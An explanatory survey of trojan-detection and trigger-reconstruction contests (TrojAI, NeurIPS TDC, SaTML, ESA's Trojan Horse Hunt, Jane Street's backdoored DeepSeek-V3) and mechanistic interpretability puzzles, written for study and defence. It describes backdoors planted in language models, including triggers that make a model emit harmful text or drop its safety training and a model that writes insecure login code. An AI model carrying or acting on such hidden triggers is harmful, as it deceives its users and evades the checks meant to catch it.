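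Under the contest's rules, Ex-Ray was right to dismiss a natural patch, because the answer key listed the network as clean. But if a small sticker makes a traffic-sign classifier fail, its buyer has a safety problem whether or not someone planted the weakness. TrojAI's score therefore penalised detectors for reporting some real weaknesses, and a team could improve its ranking by designing its detector to ignore them. Reese and colleagues think some of the methods can help people find and fix such weaknesses, but the rounds did not measure this.

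In the March 2021 round on text sentiment, some networks that the answer key listed as clean turned out to have been poisoned. Entrants also solved that round immediately, and the testers left it out of their later analysis.

False alarms would matter even more in a search of public models, because trojans there are probably rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, where half the networks are trojaned, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one network in 1,000 is trojaned, a search of 100,000 networks catches 90 of the 100 trojaned ones and wrongly flags 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct. Researchers have run TrojAI's detection methods on models from public collections and found no coordinated attacks.

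## Contests to reconstruct hidden triggers

In most rounds of TrojAI, entrants had to determine whether a network had a trojan. An engineer who learns that a network has one will also want to know the trigger, to block inputs that contain it or look for it in the training data. Several contests have required entrants to find the trigger, which proved much harder than detecting a trojan and was also harder to score.

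### Locating a patch in an image

The Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022 had a detection track and an analysis track. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained thousands of small image classifiers for it, as they describe in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). To make the trojans hard to detect, they started from clean networks and penalised changes that would make the trojaned ones look unusual. In the detection track, entrants had to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. In the analysis track, every network had a trojan, and entrants had to name the target class and mark the trigger's position and shape.

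The position score was intersection over union, which is the area that the guess and the true patch share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true patch is 4 by 4 pixels, and the guess is the same size but two pixels too far to the right. They share 8 pixels and together cover 24, so the score is 8/24, or about 33%.

The best detector of trojaned networks had an AUC of 0.9998, and the best entry for identifying the target class, the wrong answer that the trojan causes, was right 98.6% of the time. Entrants located the triggers only roughly, with a best score of 28.4%, though this was far above the better baseline's 6.6%.

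The winning detector relied on weight statistics, as some TrojAI detectors did. Such a program can identify trojaned networks by their unusual weights without determining what the trigger looks like.

The analysis track also drew fewer teams. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, count 18 teams in the detection track and five in the analysis track. They think detection was probably more popular because it was simpler or because more existing methods applied to it.

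### A thousand triggers in one language model

The 2023 challenge moved to language models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) gives its aim as better methods for detecting "hidden functionality". The organisers trained a model from the public Pythia family to produce 100 fixed, harmful strings of text, each in response to any of ten triggers. The triggers were mostly innocent-looking phrases. Entrants received the original model, the altered model, all 100 outputs and the 200 triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800. One track used a model with 1.4 billion weights, and another used one with 6.9 billion.

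*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) explains the two scores, which counted equally. One measured how closely the model's response to each submitted phrase matched the harmful output. The other, recall, measured how closely the submitted phrases matched the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, the organisers found the most similar submitted phrase, then averaged these similarities. They measured similarity with BLEU, a formula from machine translation that counts the words and short runs of words that two texts share. If an output had two planted triggers, and the closest submissions had similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, its recall would be 0.2.

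The winning entry scored 0.987 for producing the outputs and 0.167 for recall, an average of 0.577. According to Maloyan and colleagues, an entrant could get a similar recall, 0.14 to 0.17, by submitting random sentences of the same general kind as the published triggers, because short texts share words by accident. An entry with a perfect score for producing the outputs and a recall of 0.15 would have averaged 0.575.

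Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) state in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that nobody found the planted triggers. Their team won the track for the smaller model. Like the other leading teams, it used an automatic search that starts with an arbitrary phrase and repeatedly swaps words to make the harmful output more likely.

Another entrant, Suri, tried to improve recall by continuing to search after finding phrases that worked, then submitting those that made the output most probable (*My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*). Suri chose them this way because the published triggers made their outputs very probable. Recall rose from about 13% to 16%, which guessing could also achieve.

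Entrants could not easily have improved their recall by tuning guesses to the leaderboard. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the final phase used a different altered model from the practice phase and limited each entrant to five submissions in total.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The searches failed to recover the planted triggers because the model also responded to many unintended triggers, which are other phrases that produce the same output. For example, the organisers might train a model to answer "the lighthouse opens at noon" with a fixed sentence about apples. A search might then find that "noon lighthouse ticket ticket" produces the same sentence with even higher probability, although that phrase is not in the answer key.

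Straznickas and colleagues think that some unintended triggers may already exist in the original model, but that many are a side effect of planting the intended ones. To measure how serious the problem was, they started their search from known planted triggers. The search stayed at a planted trigger if no nearby phrase worked better, and otherwise moved away. It stayed for about 33% of the triggers in the final model of the smaller track, and for only 5.5% in the practice model. A search that optimises only for high probability is therefore unlikely to find most of the planted triggers.

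The organisers had trained the final model further to make the triggers more specific and harder to find with standard searches, which probably explains the improvement from 5.5% to 33%. But Straznickas and colleagues report that this training also frustrated their attempts to work out what had changed inside the model.

Straznickas and colleagues found one unexplained clue to the model's internal structure. A known trigger for one output was a good starting point when searching for triggers for a completely unrelated output, and the search sometimes took only one to three steps. Suri noticed the same connection and, without needing to understand it, used it to raise a combined score from about 20% to about 30%. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that the planting process linked the trojans internally, and would have investigated this next.

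The answer key is incomplete because it omits unintended triggers. These phrases are real weaknesses, like the natural patches in TrojAI, but they earn almost nothing for recall. Suri sees a use for the exact planted phrase, which, unlike an unintended trigger, could help investigators trace poisoned text to its source and keep it out of future training data. The score therefore combined two different tasks, finding phrases that trigger the behavior and recovering the planted ones, and entrants did well only at the first.

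BLEU made the marking even stricter, because it gives little credit for a phrase that has the right meaning but different words. In the SaTML vision contest, by contrast, the organisers could accept "flowerpot" for a potted plant.

The problem would be worse for someone who did not know the harmful outputs in advance. The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that ordinary training teaches a model many responses that resemble trojans. For example, starting a message with "Respond Spanish:" makes it answer in Spanish. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would therefore raise many false alarms.

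Straznickas and colleagues add that a real investigator would usually also lack the sample triggers and the original model. They warn that a trigger could be impossible to recover if the attacker used certain cryptographic techniques. Maloyan and colleagues note, however, that published work had demonstrated this only for toy models.

The SaTML conference hosted a related language-model contest in 2024. The organisers had planted a trigger phrase in each of several models. The phrase disabled the model's safety training whatever the user asked, and entrants had to find it. The organisers later released the models and data for research.

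### The Trojan Horse Hunt

The European Space Agency (ESA) avoided some of these difficulties by asking for numbers instead of phrases. Its Trojan Horse Hunt ran on Kaggle from May to August 2025 and offered $1,000 in prizes. The contest used models that forecast telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground. Operators must retrain such models regularly as conditions change, so an attacker has repeated chances to insert altered data. Kotowski and colleagues, who organised the contest, describe a worst case in which false forecasts repeatedly send a spacecraft into safe mode.

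The organizers trained a clean model on 14 years of measurements from three channels of one mission. The model takes the last 400 values of each channel, at ten-minute intervals, and predicts the next 400. The organizers then made 45 copies by training the clean model further. In 44 of these, they planted a trigger by adding a 75-step pattern to part of the training data at regular intervals. When one of these models receives data containing the pattern, it repeats the pattern in its forecast. The remaining copy, number 37, had no trigger and was included to test for false alarms.

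Entrants received the clean data, the clean model and the 45 copies. They knew how long the triggers were and that the models would repeat them, but not the triggers' shapes or the delay before the repetition. For each copy, they had to submit 225 numbers, one for each time step on each of the three channels. The leaderboard used 15 of the copies, and the final ranking used the other 30. Each team could submit three times a day.

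The error for one trigger is

(1/225) × Σ min(|true value − guess| / range, 1).

The range is the difference between the largest and smallest true values, always counting zero as one of them. For example, if a trigger has only four values, 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0, its range is 0.05. An entrant guesses 0, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. The first guess is exact, and the next two are each wrong by 0.01, or 0.2 of the range. The last is wrong by 0.06, or 1.2 times the range, which the formula caps at 1. The error is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1)/4, or 0.35.

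Including zero in the range prevents division by zero for flat triggers. Trigger 12, for instance, has the value −0.05 throughout, so its range would be 0 without this rule and is 0.05 with it. For the model without a trojan, the organisers set the range to one billionth, so almost any value other than zero receives the full penalty of 1.

The contest drew 217 teams. The table shows the average error over the 30 models in the final ranking, where lower is better.

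| Answer | Error |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 |
| Popular public notebook | 0.098 |
| Second place | 0.051 |
| Winner | 0.044 |

Half the teams beat the all-zero answer, and 34% beat the baseline, which was an automatic search similar to the trigger inversion in TrojAI. Many of the teams that beat the baseline had reused the public notebook, and only 14 teams improved on the notebook.

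### Why an empty answer did well

An all-zero answer contains no information about any model, yet its error is only slightly higher than the baseline's, mainly because many triggers affect only one or two channels. Half of the 90 channels across the 30 models in the final ranking have no trigger, so a row of zeros is exactly right for them.

Zeros are often fairly close on the other channels too. Trigger 18, for example, is a single cycle of a sine wave on one channel, between −0.05 and 0.05. Its range is 0.10 and its average distance from zero is about 0.032, so a row of zeros has an error of 0.32 on that channel. The other two channels are empty, so the overall error is a third of this, about 0.11.

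A wrong guess at a trigger's shape can easily score worse than all zeros. If an entrant submits the right wave upside down, the error doubles, to 0.64 on the affected channel and 0.21 overall. The formula therefore favors cautious entries, and all the top entries included an important step that set a channel to zero when the model showed no clear response. Finding out which channels a trojan affects is a sensible goal for an investigator, but a modest improvement on the all-zero score may show only that a team did this well, not that it recovered any shapes. Kotowski and colleagues saw a clear difference in quality between reconstructions with errors around 0.10 and those with errors around 0.05.

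The model without a trojan was a weak test for false alarms. Its correct answer was all zeros, and 170 teams submitted exactly that. The second-place team entered the zeros by hand because its program had failed to converge on an answer. One clean model among 45 also gives little evidence of how often a method would report a trigger in a harmless network.

### The winning search

The winner, Ambros Marzetta, assumed that people had designed the triggers and would have chosen simple, conspicuous shapes. His program worked as follows:

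1. It tried 35 shapes, such as steps, lines and square waves, on different combinations of channels and kept the best.
2. It made small changes to the chosen shape, for example by shifting, stretching or tilting it, and kept those that helped.
3. It refined all the values by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each value would affect the score and adjusts them accordingly.
4. It replaced the guess with the model's own response to it, and repeated this.
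5. It set a channel to zero if all its values were below 0.005.

The first three steps need a score that works without the answer key. Let *x* be a stretch of clean data, *f* the suspect model and *d* the guessed trigger. The model's response to the guess is *G*(*d*) = *f*(*x* + *d*) − *f*(*x*), the change in the forecast when the program adds the guess to the data. For the true trigger, the response should look like the trigger itself. But a program that only looked for a close match would settle on a guess of all zeros, because adding nothing changes nothing. Marzetta's score was therefore

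size of *G*(*d*) / ((size of *G*(*d*) − *d*)^1.3 + 0.0001).

The numerator rewards a strong response, and the denominator penalises a mismatch between the response and the guess. An all-zero guess scores 0.

Step 4 uses the fact that the true trigger in these trojans is a fixed point of *G*, meaning that *G* returns it unchanged. In an invented example with three values, the true trigger is (0, 0.05, 0) and the current guess is (0.02, 0.04, 0). The model returns (0.01, 0.045, 0), which the program submits as its next guess. The model then returns (0.005, 0.0475, 0), so the errors halve each time. The step needs no score, but it works only if the model's output is closer to the true trigger than the guess was. If the output is further away, repeating the step makes the guess worse. Kotowski and colleagues report that the step greatly improved some triggers, but that gradient descent was still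 necessary.

The assumption about human designers is a guess about the organisers and would not help against an attacker who generated a trigger at random. The organisers anticipated this and made trigger 19 a random, rapidly changing pattern. Marzetta's program reconstructed it accurately, so its search could find patterns unlike its starting shapes. The third-placed team also reconstructed it accurately, but the second-placed team did worse because its program smoothed every answer.

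Unintended triggers affected the scores even in this contest. Trigger 20 is a short burst of waves, and the model with this trojan reacted in much the same way when the burst came slightly earlier or later. The top three teams all found roughly the right shape, but none placed it exactly in the middle, and they lost points for this. Kotowski and colleagues had tried to avoid triggers with severe versions of this problem, so exact reconstruction would probably be harder in general than it was in this contest.

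### Participation, help and computing time

Only 230 (16%) of the 1,396 people who registered for the Trojan Horse Hunt submitted anything. The average was 32% across 24 other community contests on Kaggle that ended in 2025 and had similar prizes, and none of them had a lower rate. Kotowski and colleagues attribute this to the task, which was unfamiliar, took effort to understand and had few existing methods to build on.

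For the two trigger tracks of 2023, CodaLab lists 188 and 121 registered participants, while Suri's account gives 26 and 16 ranked entries. Across all tracks of the 2022 challenge, Mazeika and colleagues report submissions from 70 of the 193 teams that joined, or 36%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because several participants may belong to one team.

The Trojan Horse Hunt had 217 teams, while none of the four earlier trojan contests that Kotowski and colleagues list had more than 44 in any task. But not all 217 teams made independent attempts, since those in 15th to 30th place had all copied the public notebook.

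The task was hard even though the organisers gave entrants a lot of help. Giving them a clean reference model was realistic, since an agency checking an update would still have the version it already trusts. The scoring formulas of the two best entries used only the suspect model and clean data, so these searches might also work without a reference model.

Telling entrants that each model repeats its trigger was less realistic. Both formulas and the fixed-point step depend on this repetition. An attacker could instead make a spike on one channel cause a false drop on another, and the true trigger would then score badly.

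The organisers also set no limit on computing time. Marzetta's program took 13 hours to process all 45 models on a Kaggle machine with two graphics processors, or about 17 minutes per model. The second-placed program took just over an hour in total. Seventeen minutes is short enough for a single safety check, but an investigator who had to repeat the search for every combination of 20 possible trigger lengths and 10 possible delays would need more than two days per model. Kotowski and colleagues recommend that future contests limit computing time or use many more models, and include several triggers per model and more complicated responses.

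### Search against inspection

Kotowski and colleagues had expected some of the top teams to compare the weights of the clean and poisoned models or use explanation techniques. They learned the methods of seven of the top 14 teams, and all seven had searched for inputs that produced the right kind of output. Some of these methods needed the weights for gradient descent, but only to calculate which way to adjust a guess. None showed how the model stored the trigger or produced the response. The organisers do not know whether other teams tried to inspect the models and did worse, or whether nobody tried.

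In the 2023 challenge, too, Maloyan and colleagues found that simple black-box searches were enough to produce the harmful outputs. Both contests told entrants either the exact output or that the output would copy the trigger. In a 2026 contest run by the trading firm Jane Street, entrants knew neither the triggers nor what these would make the models do. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, they received the weights of three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, a public language model with 671 billion weights, and could also request the models' replies and activations online. The contest also included a small warm-up model.

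*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports the organisers' results. About 15 people solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody solved the other two. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi.

The same account shows that searching through prompts can mislead when the target output is unknown. When a setup message gave the current year as 2025, the first large model wrote a login program that compared passwords as plain text. Without the message, or with the year 2026, it used a safer method. This was not the fault Jane Street had planted, although the effect was repeatable and looked like a planted fault.

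Another entrant found that fault by inspecting the weights. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes weeks of fruitless work with prompts and activations. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the public model's weights from the altered model's and looked for the words and symbols most closely aligned with the difference. In three early layers, these often contained the letter O or a full stop. With help from Google's Gemini model, the entrant formed a hypothesis from this clue and tested it by typing in small grids of Os and dots. The model then showed its planted behaviour by working out the next step of the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours.

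This was only one success, and it depended on having the public original for comparison. The same entrant also compared the weights of the other two large models with the original, but found no clear pattern and did not solve them.

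## Reverse-engineering puzzles on small networks

In other contests, entrants receive a small trained network and must explain how it works, which the trigger contests did not require. These contests belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to describe a network's calculation step by step in terms of its weights and activations.

Stephen Casper set two such challenges in February 2023, before he helped organise the SaTML contest. He wrote in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that too much of the field's progress had been on "streetlight" problems, which researchers had picked because their methods could solve them. He wanted to see how solvers would do on problems they had not chosen.

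Casper trained each network on labels from a secret rule. Entrants had to recover the rule as a short program and explain, with evidence, how the network worked. He and Neel Nanda offered to give $750 to charity for the first solution to each challenge. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, working about 24 hours on each and running tests for a few more days.

### The image network

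Casper relabelled MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with zeros and ones. His rule compared each image with one picture of a "1" and added up the differences in brightness over all the pixels. An image was labelled 1 if the total was small or large, and 0 if it was in between. A network trained on these labels classified 95.6% of the test images correctly. Entrants received the network, the images without their new labels, and the picture of the "1" as a hint.

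Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, describe how they found the rule:

1. They examined the 200 units just before the output. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, they reduced the 200 activations to two numbers per image. On a plot, the images formed a V. Those that the network labelled 0 lay at the corner, and those that it labelled 1 lay along the two arms.
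2. They generated a picture that strongly activates each unit. The units that mattered fell into two groups, one with pictures like a "1" and one with pictures like its photographic negative. Each group corresponded to one arm of the V.
3. They ran the hint picture through the network, and it landed at the far end of one arm. The most extreme image on the other arm, a "0", told them nothing, but the negative of the hint picture fit that arm perfectly.
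4. They tried formulas until one matched the network's labels. It multiplies each pixel of an image by the corresponding pixel of the hint picture minus 0.5, and adds up the products. If the sum falls within a middle band, the label is 0. This agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

The formula is almost equivalent to Casper's rule. Suppose pictures have only four pixels, the hint is (1, 1, 0, 0) and an image is (1, 0.5, 0, 0.25). Casper's total difference is 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75. The solvers' sum is 0.5 + 0.25 − 0 − 0.125 = 0.625. If every pixel of the hint is 0 or 1, the difference equals the number of ones minus twice the sum, here 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, so a middle band of one measure corresponds to a middle band of the other. The match is approximate for the real hint picture because some of its pixels are grey. Casper confirmed that the solution was correct.

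Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then tested their explanation on the network. They had classified 48 units as detectors of the "1", 31 as detectors of its negative, and the other 121 as unused. When they set the negative detectors to their lowest values, accuracy fell to 50% on images resembling the negative, the rate expected from guessing, but barely changed on images resembling the "1". Switching off the "1" detectors had the opposite effect.

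The strictest test was causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent according to the explanation. For example, the "1" detectors should be inactive for any image that does not resemble a "1", so swapping their activations between two such images should not change the network's answer. When all the permitted replacements were made at once, 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same, so the explanation does not account for about 6% of the network's behaviour.

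Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but he regretted giving the hint, which let one person find the rule just by experimenting with inputs. The winners also used the hint, although Casper is confident they would have succeeded without it.

Networks trained on the ordinary MNIST digit labels may be harder to explain. Anthropic researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that small MNIST networks were hard to understand once they had a hidden layer, and that the team eventually turned to language models. Casper's labels depended on similarity to a single picture, which may be why his network had a simple structure.

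### The transformer

Casper's other network was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer combines information from different positions in its input by a process called attention, then passes the result through a layer of ordinary units. This one received two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it was right on 97.3% of the other half. His secret rule starts with a score of zero and changes it as follows:

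- Add 3 if *x*² is less than 200√*y*.
- Subtract 2 if *y*² is less than 600√*x*.
- Round *x*^1.5 down to a whole number, divide by 8, add the remainder to the score and subtract 5.
- Add 5.5 if *x* + *y* is less than 133 and the score is below −3.

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. For *x* = 9 and *y* = 16, the first two steps give 3 − 2 = 1. Next, 9^1.5 is 27, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the score becomes 1 + 3 − 5 = −1. The last step does not apply, and the label is 0.

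The network did something much simpler, as the solvers report in a follow-up post with the same title. They first fixed its attention at the average pattern, so it no longer depended on the input. The network still gave the same answer for 92.9% of pairs, so they ignored attention from then on. With attention fixed, the activations that reach the next layer are just the sum of a contribution from *x* and one from *y*. Using principal component analysis, the solvers found that two directions in these activations separated most pairs labelled 0 from those labelled 1.

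In effect, the network applies two tests to each pair of inputs. Each test has a table with a value for every possible *x* and another for every possible *y*. The network adds the values for the pair and compares the sum with the test's threshold. It outputs 1 only if the pair passes both tests. In an invented example, *x* is 9 and *y* is 16. In the first test, their values are 0.6 and −0.2, and the sum, 0.4, is above the threshold of 0.1. In the second, their values are −0.5 and 0.3, and the sum, −0.2, is below the threshold of 0. The pair fails the second test, so the network outputs 0.

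The two tests matched 97.9% of the fixed-attention network's answers and 91.5% of the original network's. Causal scrubbing on the original network's activations left about 94% of answers unchanged.

Nothing in these tables corresponds to Casper's squares, roots or remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had memorised the training labels in compressed form and labelled new pairs by interpolating from their neighbours. They argued that nobody could feasibly read the rule from the weights, because the network had never learned it. Casper had asked for the program, but he accepted this answer as a solution "with an asterisk".

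### Why an explanation may not contain the rule

A smaller example shows how the two tasks differ. Suppose *x* and *y* are whole numbers from 1 to 4, and the secret rule is to output 1 if *x* times *y* is at least 6, and 0 otherwise. A network with a single unit computes *x* + *y* − 4.5 and outputs 1 if the result is positive, and 0 otherwise. For (2, 3), the product is 6 and the unit computes 0.5, so the rule and the network both output 1. For (2, 2), the product is 4 and the unit computes −0.5, so both output 0. The network matches the rule on 14 of the 16 pairs. The exceptions are (1, 4) and (4, 1), where the network outputs 1 and the rule gives 0.

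A complete explanation of this network is that it adds the numbers and compares the total with 4.5. This explanation correctly predicts the network's mistake on (1, 4), whereas somebody who knew only the rule would mispredict the network's output. But nobody could tell from the three numbers in the network, 1, 1 and −4.5, that the rule involves multiplication. Even a perfect table of labels would not settle the exact rule, because "product at least 5" and "product at least 6" give the same labels when no two of the numbers multiply to 5.

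### A rival explanation of the transformer

Another researcher later spent about a month on the same transformer and explained it differently. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* treats each value of *x* as a row of answers, one for every *y*. Under Casper's rule, a row is either constant or switches between 0 and 1 once or twice. The proposed mechanism builds each row from a few simple operations, such as pushing the whole row towards 1 or its right-hand part towards 0. The researcher picked four of the network's 1,024 units by hand, and the sum of their effects matched the network's answers for 98.7% of pairs.

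Attention also plays a role in this account. When the researcher fixed every attention head (a separately trained part of the attention stage) except two, agreement with the original network rose from 92.9% to 98.9%. These two heads seemed to carry information about *y*, which the network passes on less precisely than *x*. That may help explain why the network makes mistakes mainly near curved boundaries between the labels, which Casper had said the winning solution left unexplained. The network makes no mistakes in rows where the label does not switch.

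The two explanations may be partly compatible, since both start from separate contributions of *x* and *y*. But if the rival is right and the winning solution is wrong, then a wrong explanation passed causal scrubbing. The rival has weaker support. Its author built a similar transformer by hand that follows Casper's rule perfectly, which shows that such a mechanism can work but not that the trained network uses it. Casper found the case for the rival explanation compelling and offered another $500 for charity.

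### What the outcome suggests about larger models

Casper took the transformer as a warning. He thinks successes on selected problems have encouraged people to believe that networks learn neat programs, when they may mostly interpolate. If so, he expects attempts to explain networks thoroughly to make little progress on large models doing tasks that nobody selected for the purpose. He also sees a problem for "microscope AI", the idea that people could learn about the world by studying what a network has learned, because even a perfect understanding of the network in the multiplication example would not teach anyone the rule.

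Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider the missing rule a failure. They had mostly achieved their goal of understanding what the network was doing, and they did not expect the rule to improve their predictions of its behaviour. Casper agreed that the result was not a general defeat for the field.

For finding faults, the solvers have the better argument, because an engineer needs to know what the network does, not what its designers intended. But their answer does not resolve Casper's worry about scale. Their explanation of the transformer relies on four lists of 114 numbers. If a large model uses similar lists for millions of situations, a complete explanation might be too long for anyone to use. However, one small network trained on a deliberately awkward rule is weak evidence that large models work this way.

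Casper himself called both challenges "completely toy" and wanted future ones to be more realistic. A commenter replied that toy problems take few resources and let researchers study one difficulty at a time, which is useful for immature methods.

### Monthly puzzles

Callum McDougall adapted the idea for ARENA, a training course in AI safety research. *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (McDougall, 2023) collects puzzles on transformers trained for tasks such as adding numbers, sorting lists and decoding a Caesar cipher. Entrants knew the rule from the start and had to explain only how the network carried it out. In the August 2023 puzzle, for example, the model outputs, at each position, the first character that has appeared exactly once so far. For "abacb", the correct answers are a, a, b, b, c.

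McDougall meant the puzzles as practice with standard tools, such as reading attention patterns and measuring how much each part of a network contributes to its answer. The best explanation each month won, rather than the first correct one, and he later gave hints to attract more people. He did not expect new discoveries, but the best entrant on the November puzzle showed that a model could reach 100% accuracy without a layer he had thought it needed.

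Bau Lab, David Bau's research group at Northeastern University, revived the format in 2026 with *Mech Interp Puzzles*, citing McDougall's series as its inspiration. The April puzzle, *Max of List*, had an easy version with single digits and a harder one in which the model had to combine tens and units. The May puzzle, *Count Unique Tokens*, used a 9,600-weight transformer that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. Entrants submitted a notebook with their reasoning and plots.

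*Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, a solution to the May puzzle, describes a mechanism that is not apparent from the rule. The network divides the letters a to j into four groups, and a different attention head in its second layer counts each group. One head detects only b, another detects only f, a third counts a, d, g and h, and the last counts c, e, i and j. For a sequence containing only a, b and c, three of the heads each add one to the count. When the solver replaced a head's output with its average, accuracy fell to 0% on sequences with letters from that head's group and stayed at 100% on the rest.

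### Stricter tests of a solution

Casper, McDougall and Bau Lab all asked for written explanations, so somebody had to judge them, as in the FICO challenge. Other puzzles have answers that can be checked without a judge. *Capture the Flag Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* took one of McDougall's models, which recognises palindromes, and asked entrants to set the missing weights of one attention head by hand.

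*Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a puzzle from Jane Street, a network that output 0 for almost every input. Jane Street's staff had designed the weights by hand to carry out a program. One student worked out that the network computed MD5, a standard function that scrambles a text into 16 bytes, and compared the result with a stored value. He found the matching text, two English words, by trying combinations from a large word list. He also found that the network computed MD5 incorrectly for inputs longer than 32 characters, an error its designers had not noticed.

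The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a numerical standard for explaining the networks in *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny networks with known tasks, the largest of which has 1,408 weights. A method must estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as running the network on random examples with the same amount of computing. For a network with ten weights that compares two numbers, ARC's researchers calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432 that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. By comparison, the table that turns numbers into activations in Casper's transformer has more than 14,000 weights, and the winning explanation left about 6% of the answers unexplained.

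### Whether AI agents can solve such puzzles

Nobody appears to have published a test of AI agents on the ARENA or Bau Lab puzzles. The nearest evidence is in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 84 small transformers and told them which parts mattered. The agents could run experiments and had to describe each part and the overall task. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the overall task, describing it correctly for 83% of the networks. Descriptions of single parts were worse, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. With GPT-5.4, for instance, only 52% of attempts to run code succeeded.

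These networks were easier to reverse-engineer than Casper's transformer in one important respect, because their makers had trained them to follow the structure of a known program. Agents also saw example inputs and outputs, from which they could sometimes have guessed the task without understanding the network.

People already use agents as assistants. A later Jane Street puzzle asked solvers to put a network's scrambled layers in the right order, and *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) reports extensive use of Claude Code to solve it. That puzzle has a definite answer, and solving it does not require explaining what the network computes.

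Published solutions make it harder to test agents working alone. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with human experts' on six published problems. The agent seemed competitive, but the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, had apparently memorised the findings for at least one problem and could guess others from superficial clues. A version that could not design its own experiments did about as well. The experts' answers were not fully reliable either. They had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but in a check on 150 ordinary texts, that word received the head's strongest attention only 42% of the time. A puzzle using a newly trained network would be a fairer test than Casper's, whose solutions have been online since 2023.

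## Contests scored by a formula on a network's internals

For most of the puzzles on small networks, a person had to judge the explanation. Entrants in two later contests submitted answers that a computer could score. In one they listed the parts of a language model that matter for a task, and in the other they estimated a network's average output. Neither contest involved a planted fault.

BlackboxNLP is a yearly workshop on how language models work inside. Its 2025 contest used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which some of the organisers had helped to create. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two tracks. Entrants had to find the circuit behind a behaviour in one track, and where a model represents a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition, in the other.

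### Measuring the faithfulness of a circuit

The circuit track used four public language models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million weights to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks included two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to…", which the model should complete with "Mary". The organisers tested a model only on tasks where it was right at least 75% of the time.

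Each test input has a partner with a different correct answer. The partner of the sentence above might say that Mary gave the apple, so that the answer is "John". To test a circuit, the organisers run the model on the original sentence but give every connection outside the circuit the value it has on the partner sentence. If the circuit contains every connection that matters, the model should still answer "Mary".

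The organisers measure how much more strongly the model favours "Mary" than "John", as the difference between its output scores for the two names. The faithfulness of a circuit is

(circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline),

where the baseline is the difference when every connection has its value from the partner sentence. In an invented example, the full model favours "Mary" by 4 points. With all connections corrupted, it favours "John" by 3, so the baseline is −3. If the model favours "Mary" by 2.6 when only the circuit is intact, the faithfulness is (2.6 + 3)/(4 + 3), or 0.8.

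Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some parts of a model make the correct answer less likely. A circuit that leaves them out may favour "Mary" by 5.4 points, which gives a faithfulness of 8.4/7, or 1.2.

Entrants supplied either circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, or importance scores for all the connections, which the organisers could use to build the circuits. Two measures summarise the results. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. Suppose faithfulness is 0.4 for sizes up to 10%, 0.8 from 10% to 50%, and 1.1 above 50%. The CPR is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.1, or 0.91. The CMD is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.19.

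Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes, so someone looking for a fault would care more about CMD. Small circuits have little influence on either measure, even though they are the only ones a person could hope to read. This is because sizes up to 10% cover only a tenth of the range.

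### Averages of several methods

To find important connections, entrants started from methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of every connection in a few runs of the model. The more direct method, corrupting each connection separately and running the model again, takes too long because a model has so many connections.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined several such estimates. They averaged the importance scores from three fast methods, and also used one of the three as the starting point for a slower, more precise method. Their best entry averaged all four sets of scores. The table shows their results on the hidden test data, with the Mary and John task labeled "Names".

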